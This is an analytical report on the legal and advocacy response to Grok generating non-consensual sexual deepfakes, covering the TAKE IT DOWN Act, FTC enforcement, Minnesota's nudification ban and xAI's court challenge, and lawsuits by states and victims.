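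Others made similar mistakes in January 2026. Removal was not yet mandatory, and generating an image is not an offense under the Act. Still, a lawyer for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, suggested in The Dallas Express' *Anti-Trafficking Group Asks Feds To Investigate Grok For Deepfakes, Child Porn* that X may have violated the Act by failing to remove images or by continuing to generate them. Grok was by then posting images publicly, and the most explicit of them, especially those of children, could well have been illegal. Senator Josh Hawley nevertheless told NOTUS that he did not think anything xAI was doing violated any federal law he knew of.

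### Objections to the removal duty

Critics of the Act have mostly objected to the removal duty. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship." India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* (2026) that powerful people could use the law to get lawful speech they dislike removed from platforms. According to the Congressional Research Service, both her group and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse and works with victims, have said the duty is too broad.

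The concern is that the Act gives platforms an incentive to remove lawful pictures. They risk a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation for keeping an unlawful picture, but are immune from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. Although RAINN has written of a "verified request," the Act does not require platforms to check who is asking. Trump added to the concern in March 2025 when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." Pfefferkorn also worries about abuse and has urged platforms to publish how many requests they receive and grant.

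In *Take It Down Act*, RAINN responds that the law targets only knowing publication and protects journalistic, artistic and other lawful speech. This is a reasonable defense of the criminal part, but it does not answer the objection to the removal duty, which has no knowledge requirement or list of exceptions. Supporters could better answer that objection by citing the law's text, which requires removal requests to be signed, limits them to intimate images, and penalizes failure to "reasonably comply."

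No court had ruled on the objection when the Act passed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states had upheld state laws against publishing such images, which suggests that the Act's criminal provision would survive a free-speech challenge. Those state laws, however, had no comparable requirement for platforms to remove images. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, found it difficult to predict how a court would rule if a platform challenged enforcement.

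The Act probably does not cover bikini pictures, but Pfefferkorn advised people targeted by Grok users to request removal of them anyway, because platforms have reason to take down doubtful images to avoid penalties. If X did so, it could help many of the people targeted.

### Enforcement

In April 2026, a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act. He had made sexual images of children and of women who had not consented, and had spread them online. Gizmodo reported that he had used over 120 AI models and services. The case shows that prosecutors can use the law against someone who spreads AI-made images, but it did not test whether a company that supplies the tools is liable.

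The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including X, to remind them of their obligations. On 19 May 2026, the FTC (2026) began enforcement and opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or provide no way to make them. Gizmodo reported that the FTC also wants platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and to give each request a tracking number.

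RAINN published a step-by-step guide the same day, with links to each major platform's reporting form. In *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), RAINN called on companies to treat compliance as "a floor, not a ceiling" and promised to monitor how the law worked in practice. By then it had spent months arguing that Grok should not make such images at all, which the Act does not require. Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia University, told Gizmodo that the system leaves victims to find, document and report the images, and that reporting can itself be traumatic. She also doubted that the fines would be large enough to change companies' behavior. If the FTC counted each ignored request as one violation, a thousand ignored requests could cost a platform about $53 million.

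The available record up to early December 2026, which is thin after May, shows no federal action against X or xAI under the Act. Franks predicted in 2025 that the FTC would never use the law against the worst platforms, because it was "fighting for Trump," who has had close ties to Musk. The lack of a public case is consistent with her prediction, but it could also mean that X has complied with most requests or that the FTC is still investigating, which it can do without a public announcement.

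NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* explains that the Act gives victims no express right to sue. A separate federal law has allowed lawsuits over real intimate images since 2022, but whether it covers AI forgeries is unsettled. Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* reported in January 2026 that the outcry over Grok was adding pressure on the House to pass the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

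## What campaigns, states and courts have changed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not stop a company from making a sexual image of a real person, so people who wanted xAI to stop wrote to regulators, asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores, campaigned for a state law and sued. RAINN had a documented role in only one of these efforts, the campaign for a ban in Minnesota.

### Letters to regulators and app stores

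On 14 August 2025, within two weeks of RAINN's first statement, the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups asked state attorneys general, US attorneys' offices and the FTC to investigate Grok Imagine. They argued that xAI was knowingly helping users create and spread images that 38 states had outlawed, and that making those images could be an unfair or deceptive trade practice. They also thought the age check might breach children's privacy law, because the app preselected 2000 as the year of birth and a child could pass by accepting it.

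RAINN had described a harm and appealed to companies to follow a law. After running its own test of the tool, the federation named several laws and wrote to the officials who could enforce them.

On 5 January, after X users had begun using Grok to undress strangers in images, Winters (2026) repeated the federation's request in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*. Winters, the federation's director of AI and privacy, blamed deliberate choices by people at the company rather than an "AI gone rogue". He also asked, "If this does not lead to regulatory action, what will?", which suggests that the August letter had achieved little.

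Other groups turned to Apple and Google, whose app-store rules already prohibited this kind of content. UltraViolet (2026), a women-led gender-justice organization, started a petition on 9 January. Five days later, it and 27 other organizations wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, according to its *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations Call* (2026). The Sexual Violence Prevention Association sent its own letters to both companies, as did three senators, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office.

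The coalition cited a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok's account posted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours, compared with 79 an hour on five other leading sites combined. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the smaller figure covered only "declothing" images. The coalition also wrote that Spicy had let users undress random real people since August 2025. But one of its members, the Consumer Federation, had found that month that the preset did not work on uploaded photos.

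UltraViolet's campaign to get Apple and Google to remove Grok seems to have failed. Both companies had refused when the petition started, and in November 2026 Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, still described Grok as available through its own app.

RAINN signed neither coalition letter and is not known to have signed any other joint letter on Grok. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, which works in the same field, signed both. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) signed the federation's letter and later put Grok on its "Dirty Dozen" list of mainstream contributors to sexual exploitation (NCOSE, 2026).

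### How xAI changed Grok

| Date | Change | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI reportedly blocks Spicy videos of Taylor Swift | The Verge's test and the coverage that followed |
| 9 January 2026 | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying users | Investigations abroad, the federation's renewed request, RAINN's statement of 7 January |
| 14 January 2026 | X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | Bans in Indonesia and Malaysia, criticism of the payment requirement, the petition to Apple and Google |

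RAINN spoke out around the time of each change, but so did many others. The August block reportedly protected the one celebrity named in the headlines. The Verge's test is a more likely reason for that block than RAINN's statement, since RAINN was quoting the test.

RAINN issued its January statement two days before X introduced the payment requirement. Winters wrote that regulators in India, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe had begun to act by then. *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by OPB, describes the requirement as a response to foreign investigations and to temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia. But the two countries announced their bans just after X had limited the tool, so the bans are more likely to have led to the stricter rule on 14 January than to the payment requirement.

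Critics thought the payment requirement made matters worse. Jenna Sherman, UltraViolet's campaign director, said xAI had turned a tool of mass sexual abuse into "a special perk for paid users." The coalition estimated that X had at least a million paying subscribers, who could still use the tool.

The rule of 14 January came before some of the best-known legal action. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI later that day, KTVZ reported, so her suit cannot have prompted the rule. xAI also said it would block such edits in places where local law forbids them (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*). That gave legislators unusually direct influence, because a new law in one place could change what Grok would do there.

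xAI kept tightening its filters after January. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*, obtained complaints that users had sent to the FTC. One user in Minnesota objected that Grok now blocked every attempt to make a video from an image and wording that had worked before.

The timing is the only known evidence connecting RAINN with any of these changes. RAINN may have added to the pressure on xAI, but the company would very probably have acted in January anyway because so many governments were threatening it.

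### From removing images to preventing them

Later in January, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI. Their demands are set out in D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. They wanted xAI to explain how it would:

- make Grok incapable of creating non-consensual intimate images or CSAM
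- eliminate the images it had already produced
- take action against users who had generated illegal content
- let X users decide whether Grok could edit what they post.

The demand to make Grok incapable of creating such images and the control over editing both go much further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The control over editing would have protected people who never learned that someone had altered their photos. The attorneys general accepted that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the number of images, but wanted proof that the measures would last. They also blamed the company's product choices, including Spicy, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*. California's attorney general went further on his own and gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing to stop violations of state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney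 General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

Minnesota passed a law meant to prevent nudified images from being made, an approach RAINN had supported before Grok Imagine existed. On 27 March 2025, Montague (2025), RAINN's director of state legislative affairs, urged a Minnesota Senate committee to advance a bill against nudification technology. Montague compared such products to cocaine, which the state bans because it is harmful. RAINN therefore already supported preventing these images when it published its August statement, although that statement asked only for their removal. RAINN changed the remedy it sought for Grok in January 2026 while keeping the same general policy.

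The 2025 bill failed in negotiations between the two chambers, according to FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill*. In 2026, RAINN's Sandi Johnson testified for a new version, HF 1606. In RAINN's *Protect Victims*, she argued that criminal laws against the person who spreads an image often fail because more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. She compared the bill to Minnesota's restrictions on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine.

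Johnson also cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualized images, attributing them to "a prominent social media site" without naming X or Grok. She used the figure to illustrate what survivors go through, although the center had not measured consent. The bill covered both dedicated nudification sites and general chatbots, but her main argument, that the state should target products used primarily to cause harm, fits the nudification sites much better.

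The Minnesota Senate passed HF 1606 on 29 April. RAINN's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026) gives much of the credit to the bill's two sponsors and to survivors who had campaigned since early 2025. One survivor, Molly Kelley, was among more than 80 women whose social media photos a man had used to make sexual images. She considered him a close friend. RAINN contributed testimony, a fact sheet and publicity, so it was a significant supporter of the law but one of several.

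### What Minnesota's law requires

The law forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate part of an identifiable person not shown in the original photo. The Deep Dive's *Minnesota House To Ban AI-Generated Nudes, But One Republican Voted No* reports that the bill also bars operators from nudifying a picture on a user's behalf. It exempts tools that demand substantial human skill, which is meant to separate ordinary editing software from push-button nudifiers. The article says victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation.

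That maximum is more than nine times the federal penalty for ignoring a removal request, and a company can owe it even for an image that nobody has published.

Texas adopted a narrower rule in 2025. According to Levy and Ortutay, a site or app owner there is liable if it knew the person in an image had not consented, or if it fails to remove the image promptly after being told. This is easier on companies acting in good faith, but a company will often learn about the lack of consent only from the victim, after the image has been made.

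### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI sued Minnesota in federal court on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It did not dispute that the state may ban people from distributing AI-made nude images of others without consent. It argued that this law violates the First Amendment because it also bans lawful images, including those to which the person shown has agreed and even those that people make of themselves. xAI objected too that companies which try in good faith to block such images get no protection, and that the definition of "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public.

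If xAI is right about the definition, the law may cover some of the bikini edits that the TAKE IT DOWN Act probably misses. That would make the law more useful to the people Grok users targeted in January, but also easier to attack as too broad.

xAI had support from a critic of Musk. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, called nudification apps harmful but the law "ridiculously overbroad." He compared it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. That law survived because it punished only people who intentionally shared an image without consent, and because it had exemptions for purposes such as journalism and medical treatment.

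Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replied that nudification "robs the target of their dignity." Senator Erin Maye Quade, who sponsored the bill, had defended it on more practical grounds, saying that the only way to protect people is to require companies to stop their products from making the images. Her argument has some merit, because a generator cannot check whether the person in a photo has agreed, and a user who wants to undress a classmate can lie. But that difficulty does not justify banning users from editing photos of themselves, which is where xAI's objection is strongest.

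The courts have ruled three times, and not always for the same side:

| Date in 2026 | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | District court refuses a temporary restraining order | The law takes effect on 1 August |
| 4 September | District court refuses a preliminary injunction | The law stays in force |
| 2 October | Eighth Circuit appeals court grants an injunction during xAI's appeal | Minnesota cannot enforce the law for now |

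In September, Judge Donovan Frank found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited too long to ask for urgent help. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI disputed the finding of delay and told the appeals court that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against nudified images (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

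The appeals court paused the law in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relays a CBS report. Courts usually consider a challenger's chance of winning before granting such a pause, so the order is somewhat encouraging for xAI, but it does not declare the law unconstitutional. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* was still the network's latest story on the case in late November, and there is no sign of a later ruling. The one American law known to ban what RAINN most objected to was in force for about two months and was on hold in early December 2026.

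### Lawsuits by states and victims

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries on 23 November 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these were the first state lawsuits over Grok's sexual images. Both states rely on consumer protection law, one of the approaches the Consumer Federation had proposed 15 months earlier. They have to show that the companies misled consumers or treated them unfairly, but do not have to prove who published a given image.

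Oregon alleges that the companies advertised Grok and X as safe while knowing that they lacked standard protections, such as adequate testing before release and effective filters. The state wants civil penalties, a permanent injunction and the surrender of profits. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the companies considered the lack of safety measures "a feature, not a bug" (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, 2026). In its complaint, Virginia describes Spicy as a mode "built to produce nudity." No court has tested any of these allegations.

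Accounts of the suits differ on what Spicy did. Silverman reports that Oregon described it as a preset that turned AI-generated images into sexualized clips, which matches the federation's test. Stanciuc reports that the states allege it could sexualize an existing photo of a person. If the states mean uploaded photos, they will need to show when xAI lifted the restriction that the federation found in August 2025.

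Reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X to the national CyberTipline rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon presents this as a sign of weak safeguards, but the totals include material on X that Grok did not make, and closer monitoring by the companies would also have raised them.

Three Tennessee teenagers have also sued, alleging in a proposed class action that Grok was used to make sexual images of them as minors. According to the suit, Dupré reports, abusers used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos to generate illegal material, which they spread online. If the teenagers prove this, it would be a clear example of harm to people who are not famous, which RAINN's August statement left out.

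The DEFIANCE Act would make some lawsuits easier. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, Axios reported. It would cover producing and soliciting an image as well as distributing it, so it could apply to pictures that someone made and kept or sent privately. No House vote had been reported by early December. RAINN has no known public position on the bill, which is surprising because it has argued firmly for stopping these images before anyone shares them.

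### xAI's defense

xAI says that it prohibits these images, and that the people who make them are breaking its rules. Its policy bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and showing anyone's likeness in a pornographic manner. When xAI sued a South Carolina user in July 2026, it described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control," as Novak reports. It accused the user of a calculated scheme to turn that tool to criminal ends.

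After Oregon and Virginia sued, the company replied that protecting children was "non-negotiable" and that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said offenders had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards," and that it had promptly tightened them. The company said its software now screens every request before Grok makes an image and checks every result. It also said it acts against offending accounts, notifies law enforcement and wants offenders prosecuted.

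xAI can point to some results. It told the court in July that it had sent 73,604 reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026, and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. The center has criticized the quality of its reports. Oregon's complaint, citing data given to Congress, says that fewer than 13,500 of more than 135,000 reports that xAI had made since the start of 2025 were initially usable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. Even so, 244 arrests would be a real contribution.

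The "neutral tool" argument is weaker because a company that screens every request and checks every picture decides what its model will make. xAI showed this when it changed Grok's behavior on 14 January. Winters and RAINN's Johnson both argue that such decisions make a company responsible for the results. xAI's written policy may not help it much either, since Oregon cites the company's promises about safety as part of the deception.

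xAI's account of determined rule-breakers fits some users, perhaps including the man it sued. It does not fit early January 2026, when people undressed strangers by asking Grok in a public reply. They had few safeguards to circumvent. The company has a better argument about the present, because no filter stops everyone, and a law that penalizes every failure equally gives little credit to a company that has seriously tried to prevent them.
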